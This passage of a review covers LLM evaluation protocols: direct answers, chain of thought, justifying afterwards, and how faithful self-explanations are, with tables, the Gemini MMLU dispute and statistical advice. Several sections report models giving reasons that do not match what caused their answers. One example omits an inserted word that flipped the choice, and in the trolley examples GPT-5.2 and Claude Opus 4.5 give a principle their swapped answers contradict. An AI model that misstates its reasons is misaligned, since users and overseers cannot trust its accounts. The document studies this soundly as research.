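Accuracy rises if $a$ is below $r/(r+b)$. Lee tested small models with hidden reasoning off. The models first chose an option without writing any reasoning, then replied freely to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and chose again. The table shows how the results varied with the length limit on that reply.

| Model and test | Limit (tokens) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
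|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3 | 8.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2 | 13.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8 | 13.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1 | 12.6 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 21.3 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 49.6 | 3.6 | +3.9 |

With a higher token limit, the models corrected many more wrong answers but changed few additional right ones to wrong. Low limits may therefore have made models look worse at self-correction in earlier experiments, such as those of Laban and colleagues, who allowed 200 tokens.

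However, the gains in Lee's experiment may have little to do with the challenge. The models chose their first answer without reasoning and their second after up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the improvement could largely be the usual benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. To separate the effect of the challenge from that of the reasoning, Lee would have needed a condition with equally long replies to a neutral request, such as "Please explain your answer."

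The break-even rule also shows why revision becomes riskier as models improve. If a model's first answers are right 95% of the time, it has 19 right answers for every wrong one. Revision then raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils.

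## What a justification given afterwards says about the answer

A model usually keeps its first answer when asked to justify it, and the justification reads like an account of how the model reached that answer. The account may be wrong even when it sounds right, because the model writes it to fit a question and an answer that are already in the text. Reading a justification still makes it easier to predict how the model will answer similar questions, although this does not prove that the stated reason was the real one.

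### Reasons that fit the answer

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-72B to choose which of two sentences violates common sense and then explain its choice. The options were that summers are always rainy and that they are always cold. The model picked the rainy one and explained that summers are typically warm or hot, not rainy.

The researchers then inserted the word "tragic" before "summers" in the rainy sentence and asked again. The model picked the cold sentence, with a probability of almost 100%, and explained that summers are typically warm, not cold. The inserted word almost certainly caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt had changed and the temperature was 0. But the explanation does not mention the word. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, and each supports the answer the model had given.

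In the notation used earlier, the model draws its justification from $p(c \mid x, \delta, y)$, so $c$ only has to be a likely continuation of the question, the instruction and the answer. Suppose a model considers "yes" and "no" equally probable, and sampling happens to produce "yes". Chance decided the answer, but the justification will probably give some other reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a perfectly faithful explanation would report such uncertainty, but they never saw an explanation that did.

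A justification given afterwards can still be true, because the model can use what it computed when it read the question while writing the justification, and some of that computation may have led to the answer.

### Plausible, faithful and predictive

An explanation can be plausible, meaning it sounds convincing to people, without being faithful to what produced the answer. The second explanation about summers is plausible but leaves out the word that changed the answer.

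Siegel and colleagues call reasoning text causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model decided. A justification written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense. Experiments that cut or corrupt a chain of thought do not test this kind of faithfulness.

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise similar patient. Mayne and colleagues treat this as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat it only as a measure of usefulness, because an explanation can improve a reader's predictions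 without describing the model's decision process.

### Whether explaining first is more faithful

Siegel and colleagues compared the two orders in 75 models, using questions about common sense and about whether one sentence follows from another. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the questions, about 20,000 times per dataset, and checked whether each insertion changed the answer and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. This gives two rates:

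$$m_1 = P(\text{word mentioned} \mid \text{answer changed}), \qquad m_0 = P(\text{word mentioned} \mid \text{answer unchanged})$$

An older test used only $m_1$, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Doing so would also raise $m_0$ to 1, and the explanations would not show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore asked instruction-tuned models for explanations of different lengths and combined the pairs of rates into one score. The score is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to changes in the answer, and 1 if the model mentions exactly the words that mattered.

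Explaining before answering typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the order made little difference because these tasks don't require the model to reason in advance. So the result may not apply to multi-step problems, where the answer depends on the written reasoning.

They also show that comparing protocols by the correlation between mentions and changes can be misleading. If $m_1$ is 0.8 and $m_0$ is 0.2, their formula gives a correlation of 0.60 when half of the insertions change the answer, but only 0.15 when about 1% do. On the common-sense sentences, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Two protocols could therefore get different correlations because their answers change at different rates, even if their explanations are equally informative.

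The test is crude because it checks only for the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and counts a remark that the word is irrelevant as a mention. Good scores may also come from imitation. Models without instruction tuning, which copied the style of human explanations, scored about as well as instruction-tuned ones. If a task has one natural solution, a model can solve it that way, explain it as a person would, and so give a true explanation without any insight into its own decision. Imitation would not produce a true explanation if the real reason were one that people disapprove of, since a model trained to sound acceptable would be unlikely to state it.

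An earlier test by Huang and colleagues also found no clear advantage for either order. They deleted the words ChatGPT rated as important in a film review and measured how much its verdict changed. In both orders, its ratings did about as well as two standard methods that estimate each word's importance by deleting words and running the model again. One of those methods took about 20 minutes per review, whereas ChatGPT's ratings came with its answer. But deleting a single word rarely changed the verdict much, so some of the measures barely separated good explanations from bad ones.

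Huang and colleagues also warn against directly comparing explanations given before the answer with those given after it, because changing the prompt in effect changes the model. On their 100 reviews, ChatGPT was right 85% of the time when it rated the words before answering, 88% when it rated them afterwards, and 92% when it gave no ratings. So for some reviews, the two explanations were for different answers.

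### Moral reasons before and after the decision

The same problem affects the largest comparison of moral reasoning before and after a decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups differed in size and in their members' age, gender, social status or fitness. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and gave their reasons after deciding in the other.

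Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist (they appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives), and eight are deontological (they appeal to duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable). The gap in the table is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. The last two columns show how strongly the models favoured the larger group, from 0 (never saving it) to 1 (always saving it).

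| Dilemmas about | Gap, reasons first | Gap, decision first | Larger group saved, reasons first | Larger group saved, decision first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 | 0.783 | 0.610 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 | 0.769 | 0.632 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 | 0.795 | 0.648 |
| All | 0.052 | 0.230 | 0.792 | 0.641 |

About 53% of the reasons given before the decision were consequentialist (a gap of 0.052), compared with about 62% of those given afterwards. Deontological reasons were the majority before the decision only in the dilemmas about gender and social status. Explanations given afterwards clearly shift towards consequences, as Samway and colleagues say, but their claim that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles is too strong.

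Models also favoured the larger group much more strongly when they reasoned first (0.792) than when they explained afterwards (0.641), so some of the later explanations were for choices that the same models would not have made after reasoning. The difference in reasons therefore can't be attributed to the order of the explanation alone. Comparing only the cases where both orders led to the same choice would remove this problem.

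The models saved more people when they appealed less to consequences. One explanation is that appealing to consequences does not always mean choosing to save more people. Models that often appealed to the equal value of every life, which counts as a deontological reason, also tended to save the larger group. A model that has chosen one doctor over five criminals can defend the choice by the doctor's future contribution to society, which counts as a consequentialist reason. Samway and colleagues suspect that models that decide first rely on learned associations with groups like doctors and criminals, then construct consequentialist justifications.

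Another possibility is that a model lists considerations on both sides when it reasons before deciding, but only those that support its choice when it has already decided. The mix of reasons would then differ even if the same considerations had produced both decisions.

Samway and colleagues found that, across models, the reasons given before a decision were generally more strongly related to how often a model saved the larger group than the reasons given afterwards. They take this as a sign that chains of thought are more faithful, but say they cannot establish causality. The preference for duties when reasoning first also varies between models. Five of the six reasoning models they tested gave relatively more consequentialist reasons in their thinking than a similar ordinary model gave in its chain of thought.

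### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hong and Roth compared both kinds of explanation by how well they help a reader predict a model's behaviour. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Two judge models then predicted the explained model's answer to an altered question, with and without its explanation.

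| Who predicted | Gain from a chain of thought (points) | Gain from a later justification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge model | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Stronger judge model | 14.9 | 15.6 |

Justifications given afterwards were at least as useful to the judges as chains of thought, though the differences are too small to establish that they were better. The gains may overstate how much the explanations helped, because some of the improvement probably came from the judges being more willing to guess. They were allowed to decline, and without explanations the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

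People gained much less. In a test where 28 participants saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They had already considered each question once before seeing the explanation, so the second look may also have raised their confidence. The figures combine both kinds of explanation, so they don't show which helped people more.

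The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it gave a criterion they could apply to the altered question. In other cases, a convincing detail misled them. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that it would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### The case for self-explanations

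Mayne and colleagues make the best case for trusting explanations to some degree. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most cases came from real records, such as those of heart patients or employees at risk of leaving. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models saw a tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation.

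If $a_0$ is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produced. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 28%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

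The models gave their answers and explanations in random order, and most of them could use hidden reasoning, so the study does not isolate justifications written afterwards. In its one comparison with reasoning written first, the Qwen3 models' visible explanations were a better basis for prediction than their hidden reasoning. The hidden reasoning was over five times as long on average, which may have made the important features harder to find.

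Despite these averages, in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors may have been wrong without them too. The results also varied by subject. The normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas similar to those used by Samway and colleagues. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions about those dilemmas worse.

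### A model's own explanation against another's

A reader might make better predictions after reading any sensible explanation, even one from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the top three models in each family. The last column shows the gain from other models' explanations as a percentage of the gain from the model's own.

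| Model family | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Share of the gain that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. Hidden reasoning cannot account for all of the advantage, because the advantage appeared in the Gemma models, which have no hidden reasoning, and in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off.

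The advantage is small, however. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when a model that had no part in the decision wrote the explanation. Most of the predictive value must therefore come from something any capable model can supply, such as information about which symptoms matter in heart disease.

Some of the improvement also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often expected a small change in the case to change the answer. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's rate of this error fell from 38.8% to 20.4% in cases where the answer stayed the same. An explanation that makes the first answer look well supported could reduce this error whether or not it gives the real reason for the answer.

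### Why a useful explanation may still be false

A model's own explanations can predict its answers better than an outsider's without reporting what caused any particular answer. For example, a model that generally overrates the importance of age will often let age influence its diagnoses and will often mention age when it explains them. Its explanations would then have this advantage even if it wrote each one without access to how it had reached that answer.

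A stated reason can also predict a model's answers well just because it tends to occur with the real one. For example, a model might reject loan applicants because of their postcode but say that their income is too low. If people in those postcodes usually have low incomes, the explanation will predict most of the model's decisions. To expose the false reason, a tester would have to change the income while keeping the postcode the same, then do the reverse.

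Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, that principle still required it to drive on, but it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Each model answered each version only once, so the results may be partly due to chance. Repeating both versions many times would show whether the stated principle or the victims' gender better explains the choice.

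## Which protocol makes a fair comparison

An evaluator who wants a model's reasons without changing its direct answers should ask for them in a second message, after the model has answered. Direct answers are suitable for comparison with older direct-answer scores, but they can badly understate what a model can do.

### What "fair" can mean

People who call a comparison fair may mean any of four things.

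| Meaning of "fair" | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Same prompt | How much each model reasons in reply |
| Same amount of computation | How much good the computation does |
| Same opportunity to reason | How much of the opportunity each model uses |
| Each system at its best | Prompts, settings and cost |

Giving every model the same prompt is the simplest rule, but one model can reply with a bare answer and another with a page of working. Turning thinking off does not prevent this. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that with its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. They also strictly instructed five models to write only the answer. On open-ended questions, about 40% of replies then contained only the answer, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The reasoning that models wrote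 with thinking off had probably been helping them a good deal.

Sprague and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought prompting uses more computation than direct answering, and that a fair comparison would match the two, for example by combining answers from several prompts. If a chain takes 200 tokens and a direct answer takes 5, the evaluator could collect 40 direct answers and use the most common one. The match is rough because the model has to process the question for each answer. Separate direct answers can't build on one another as the steps of a calculation do, so chain-of-thought prompting should keep much of its lead in arithmetic.

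Models given the same opportunity to reason may not use it equally. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turned on a light thinking setting in five models and gave them 100 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. If their answers differ, the cause could be the models themselves or the 80-fold gap in how much they reasoned.

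Testing each system with the prompt and settings that work best for it suits a buyer who wants to know what each can achieve. But the evaluator may work harder on one system than the other, especially if they built it.

### Reasons to ask for the answer first

Asking for the answer first makes sense when the baseline is direct answering. Sin and colleagues, who wanted to avoid the extra tokens that reasoning requires, compared answer-then-justify only with direct answering. Their results are useful to someone who can't use reasoning tokens, but they don't show whether someone who can use them should. Asking for the answer first also makes sense when comparing a new model with an older benchmark score that came from direct answers. If the new score came from chains of thought, the difference would reflect both progress in the models and the change of protocol.

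An evaluator may also want to exclude reasoning because they are studying something else. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how models judge sources of information. For part of the analysis, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer and studied its internal activity, which left no room for thinking. They then repeated the behavioural tests on four models with thinking on and off. In both modes, a source with impossible statistics influenced each model about as much as one with valid statistics. Without the repeat tests, the researchers could not have ruled out that the no-thinking setup caused this weakness.

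Answers that come first are also easier for software to read, as Liang and colleagues found with their vision models. For multiple-choice questions, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the model's first token without generating a full reply, because extracting answers from replies is "brittle to formatting, casing, and verbosity". The answer to a mathematics problem may be any number, so for those problems the researchers let the model write a complete reply and extracted the final number. The model could therefore reason in writing on the mathematics problems but not on the multiple-choice questions, which makes it risky to compare its accuracy on the two.

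Computing time alone can determine which protocol is practical. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested whether Qwen3 models could assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking made the models more than 100 times slower, so the researchers used it on only a random 10% of the test data. This is a sensible compromise, since a random sample can reveal a large effect of reasoning in much less time than a full run.

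### What direct answers can miss

Evaluators use the term under-elicitation when a test doesn't bring out all that a model can do. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark. Its score rose from about 11.5% at low reasoning effort to 30.9% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every effort level. The gap between the two models was therefore about 6 points at low effort and 25 at the maximum.

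More effort does not always improve performance. Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort, according to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which had originally listed "max". Reasoning first also lowers accuracy on some tasks, as earlier sections showed. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance therefore has to try several settings, and should choose among them using questions separate from the test. If the evaluator instead picks the best of ten settings on the test questions, part of its lead will be due to luck.

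Safety evaluators have the strongest reason to look for a model's best performance. If they want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a low score from direct answers gives false reassurance, because a user could let the model reason. Evaluators may remove other obstacles for similar reasons. For a test of automated influence campaigns in September 2026, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of a model, which does not refuse harmful requests in the usual way. A direct-answer score can also be useful, because it shows what the model can do without writing reasoning that a human or a monitoring system could inspect.

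For ordinary use, the best test protocol is the one that matches how people will use the model. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of its models and chose those that had gained most from it in a trial. In one version, the trial forced models to answer directly by starting the answer for them and cutting it short, but the team later only asked for direct answers. The chosen models then gained 13.1 points less on a set of competition problems than models chosen in a trial that matched the later use.

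### The MMLU dispute of December 2023

When Google launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023, it publicized a record that depended on the protocol. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the benchmark's paper had put at 89.8%. Google's product page compared this with the previous record, GPT-4's 86.4%, and included a footnote about "different prompting techniques".

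OpenAI had reported GPT-4's score of 86.4% for direct answers after five worked examples. For its score of 90.0%, Gemini wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the software used their most common answer. Otherwise, it used the answer Gemini gave without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement on a separate set of questions.

The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, includes scores for both models under both protocols. An appendix to *Gemini* (2023) adds two simpler comparisons.

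| Protocol | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Direct answer in the appendix | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Most common answer from 32 chains | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| 32 chains, or the direct answer if they disagree too much | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Gemini was ahead only under the most elaborate protocol. Its 90.0% was a legitimate record, but its 3.6-point lead over GPT-4's 86.4% was not a fair comparison because the two scores came from different protocols. When the protocols matched, the results ranged from a 2.7-point lead for GPT-4 to a 2.7-point lead for Gemini.

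The appendix also implies that reasoning changed many of Gemini's answers. The elaborate protocol beat the vote among 32 chains by 5 points, so the direct answer must have been right and the vote wrong on at least 5% of questions. The protocol beat direct answering by 6 points, so the vote must have been right and the direct answer wrong on at least another 6%. The vote and the direct answer therefore differed on at least 11% of questions, although their accuracies differed by only one point.

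Microsoft responded the following week with a more complex prompting method for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*. With this method, GPT-4 scored 90.10%, against 90.04% for Gemini. A 0.06-point lead between two heavily tuned procedures is almost no evidence of which model is better.

### Comparisons with people

The claim about human experts raises another problem, because no person sits an exam 32 times and submits the most common answer. Direct answering isn't equivalent to a human exam either, because people can think silently before they answer. An experimenter can limit that thinking by rushing them, but can't switch it off.

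In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants read a question without its answer options, pressed the space bar when they were ready to see the options, and then chose one with a key. They wrote no reasoning before answering, but they had a chance to think, so a model's direct answers would not have been an exact match for theirs.

The researchers also gave 70 new participants a second try at questions they had got wrong, to find out whether the mistakes were consistent. Participants then had to justify their second answer in writing. This resembles two-message justification, except that a person who has had to justify one answer may expect to justify the next and think harder about it. A model that gets each question in a new conversation can't be affected in this way, because the earlier requests for justification aren't in its context.

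Testing a model both with and without reasoning gives readers two scores to compare with the human score. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) did this with questions about sentences of increasing complexity. Its human pilot had 24 volunteers and only eight sentences, too few for a precise comparison. A report should also state how much time people had and whether they could take notes or look things up, because direct answering is better compared with people under time pressure, and chain-of-thought prompting with people who have time and paper.

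### An experiment with four arms

An evaluator can measure how asking for reasons changes a model's answers by testing all four protocols on the same questions. Each protocol is one condition, or arm, of the experiment, and comparing different pairs of arms isolates different effects.

| Arms compared | What a difference in the answers measures |
|---|---|
| Direct answering and the first answer in two-message justification | Noise between runs, because the prompts are identical |
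| Direct answering and answer-then-justify | The instruction effect of asking for a justification |
| Direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting | The instruction effect of asking for reasoning, plus the text effect |
| Answer-then-justify and chain-of-thought prompting | The text effect, plus any difference between the two instruction effects |

An evaluator can compare answer-then-justify with chain-of-thought prompting more cleanly by keeping the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible. The prompts in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) were identical except that one told the model to think and then act, and the other told it to decide and then explain. The difference in instructions may still have a small effect, which the evaluator can measure by telling the model to reason but forcing it to answer immediately, as described earlier.

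The arms have these meanings only if hidden reasoning is off, which some models don't allow.

The direct-answering arm should also be checked for visible reasoning. In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answers. They suggest reporting the share of direct answers that are longer than 16 tokens. In their tests, no more than 1% of shorter answers contained a step of reasoning, compared with 44% to 68% of longer ones, depending on the benchmark. On mathematics, a trial of 50 questions was enough to estimate the share well.

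Examples that show only answers help keep direct answers short. On GSM8K, adding five of them cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when Ariel and colleagues only requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when they forced one. Accuracy fell in the first case because the examples stopped the models from reasoning when they weren't supposed to, not because they made the models worse at answering directly.

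### A worked example with 500 questions

Suppose a model answers 500 questions under each protocol, with hidden reasoning turned off. It gets 300 right (60%) when it answers directly. The table uses invented numbers to compare two other protocols with that baseline.

| Result compared with direct answering | Answer-then-justify | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 30 | 120 |
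| Right answers that became wrong | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers | 12 | 30 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 62.4% | 80.0% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +2.4 | +20.0 |
| McNemar statistic | 3.0 | 71.4 |
| $p$-value | about 0.08 | below 0.000001 |

McNemar's test checks whether a change in accuracy could easily be chance. It uses only the questions that switched between right and wrong. If the protocol had no overall effect on accuracy, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, the statistic is

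$$\frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l}$$

For answer-then-justify this is $(30-18)^2/48 = 3.0$, and for chain-of-thought prompting it is $(120-20)^2/140 \approx 71.4$. The $p$-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if chance alone decided each switch. In 48 tosses of a fair coin, a split of 30 to 18 or more uneven happens about 8% of the time by the usual approximation and about 11% by an exact calculation, while a split of 120 to 20 in 140 tosses essentially never happens.

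The test is more sensitive than comparing the two percentages as if they came from different questions. That incorrect comparison would give a $p$-value of about 0.44 for answer-then-justify, because it doesn't account for the many questions on which the two protocols agree.

A $p$-value of 0.08 does not show that the request for a justification has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.3 to +5.1 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a useful gain. With three times as many questions and the same proportions, the test statistic would be 9.0 and the $p$-value about 0.003. For chain-of-thought prompting, the interval is about 16 to 24 points, so 500 questions are more than enough to show a gain.

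The table doesn't contain enough information to test answer-then-justify against chain-of-thought prompting. Their accuracies differ by 17.6 points, but to run the test, the evaluator would have to go back to the individual answers and count how many questions each method got right that the other got wrong.

### How much change is noise

McNemar's test accounts for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, but not for variation between runs or between wordings of the same request. An evaluator can measure both kinds of variation by repeating the direct-answering arm, first with the same prompt and then with several rewordings.

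Suppose two runs of the direct prompt differ on 5 of the 500 answers. Two wordings of it differ on 45, and one gets 7 more questions right than the other. Answer-then-justify changed 60 answers and got 12 more right, which is not much more than a rewording can do. Chain-of-thought prompting changed 170 and got 100 more right, so its effect clearly exceeds this variation. To show that asking for a justification helps in general, the evaluator would also need to test several wordings of that request and compare the averages.

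Madur put each of 100 dilemmas to each model three times with thinking on and three times with it off. The three verdicts differed on between 0 and 7 dilemmas, depending on the model and mode. Turning on thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of dilemmas for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Taking the majority of three verdicts removes some of the noise, but a 1% change is still too small to attribute to thinking. Madur's prompt also asked for the verdict before the reasons, so the results compare thinking with answer-then-justify, not with direct answering.

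Wording can also affect comparisons between models. Ariel and colleagues reworded the request for a direct answer and compared how much each model gained from chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, the rewording changed which model gained more in 13% of pairs. This fell to 1% when they forced the direct answers, because the models could no longer reason more or less depending on the wording.

An evaluator who runs many tests can expect some low $p$-values by chance. Madur found that thinking brought the five models' verdicts closer together on the 21 dilemmas where they had disagreed, with a $p$-value of 0.026. The result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study.

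### Getting reasons without disturbing the baseline

Suppose an evaluator has 500 direct answers from a model and wants experts to review the model's reasons for those answers. The evaluator adds "and justify your answer" to the prompt and runs the test again, and 60 of the answers change. The experts would then read reasons for 60 answers that are not in the baseline.

With two-message justification, the evaluator leaves the original prompt unchanged, saves the answer, and only then asks for reasons, so every justification belongs to an answer in the baseline. If the model is still available, the evaluator can ask for reasons long after the test by putting the question and the saved answer back into a conversation and adding the request. Reusing the saved answer is safer than asking the question again, because a new run might produce a different answer.

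The method works only if nothing before the answer reveals that the model will be asked for reasons. Each question therefore needs its own conversation. Otherwise, the request and the model's justification for question 1 become part of the prompt for question 2.

Putting the answer field first in a JSON template does not give the same protection. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) asked models to pick out evidence from a text and explain it in a specified language, and tried both orders. The researchers argue that the language instruction can influence the choice of evidence even when the evidence comes first. The evidence chosen in the two orders had an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical. That fits their argument, but the overlap would also be high if the instruction had no influence on the evidence.

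Two-message justification requires an extra call to the model and gives up any improvement that a request for reasons might bring. If the product will ask for an answer and reasons in one message, the evaluator should test answer-then-justify, because that is what users will get.

### What to report

Developers now often report the reasoning effort alongside a score. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model scored highest among frontier models on FrontierCode "even at medium effort". According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the system card, the results for the closely related Mythos 5 were averaged over five trials at maximum effort. An effort label is less informative than a token count because two companies' "medium" settings may involve very different amounts of reasoning. Madur reports each model's exact setting and the average number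 of reasoning tokens it used.

Independent testers must also decide which system they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how safeguards in Claude Fable 5 could trigger a refusal or pass the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others counted refusals and the older model's answers as part of the product. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different scores for the same release.

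A reader can judge a comparison of protocols if the report includes:

- the full prompts, including system messages, examples and the required order of answer and reasons
- the reasoning setting, the average number of reasoning tokens, and the share of replies that hit the length limit
- how the evaluator obtained direct answers, and how many of them were longer than 16 tokens
- how many replies the software could not read in each arm, and which answer counted when a reply contained two
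- the numbers of gains, losses and changes from one wrong answer to another, with a confidence interval for the change in accuracy
- the flip rates between repeated runs and between rewordings of the same request
- how many prompts and settings the evaluator tried, and which questions decided the choice among them
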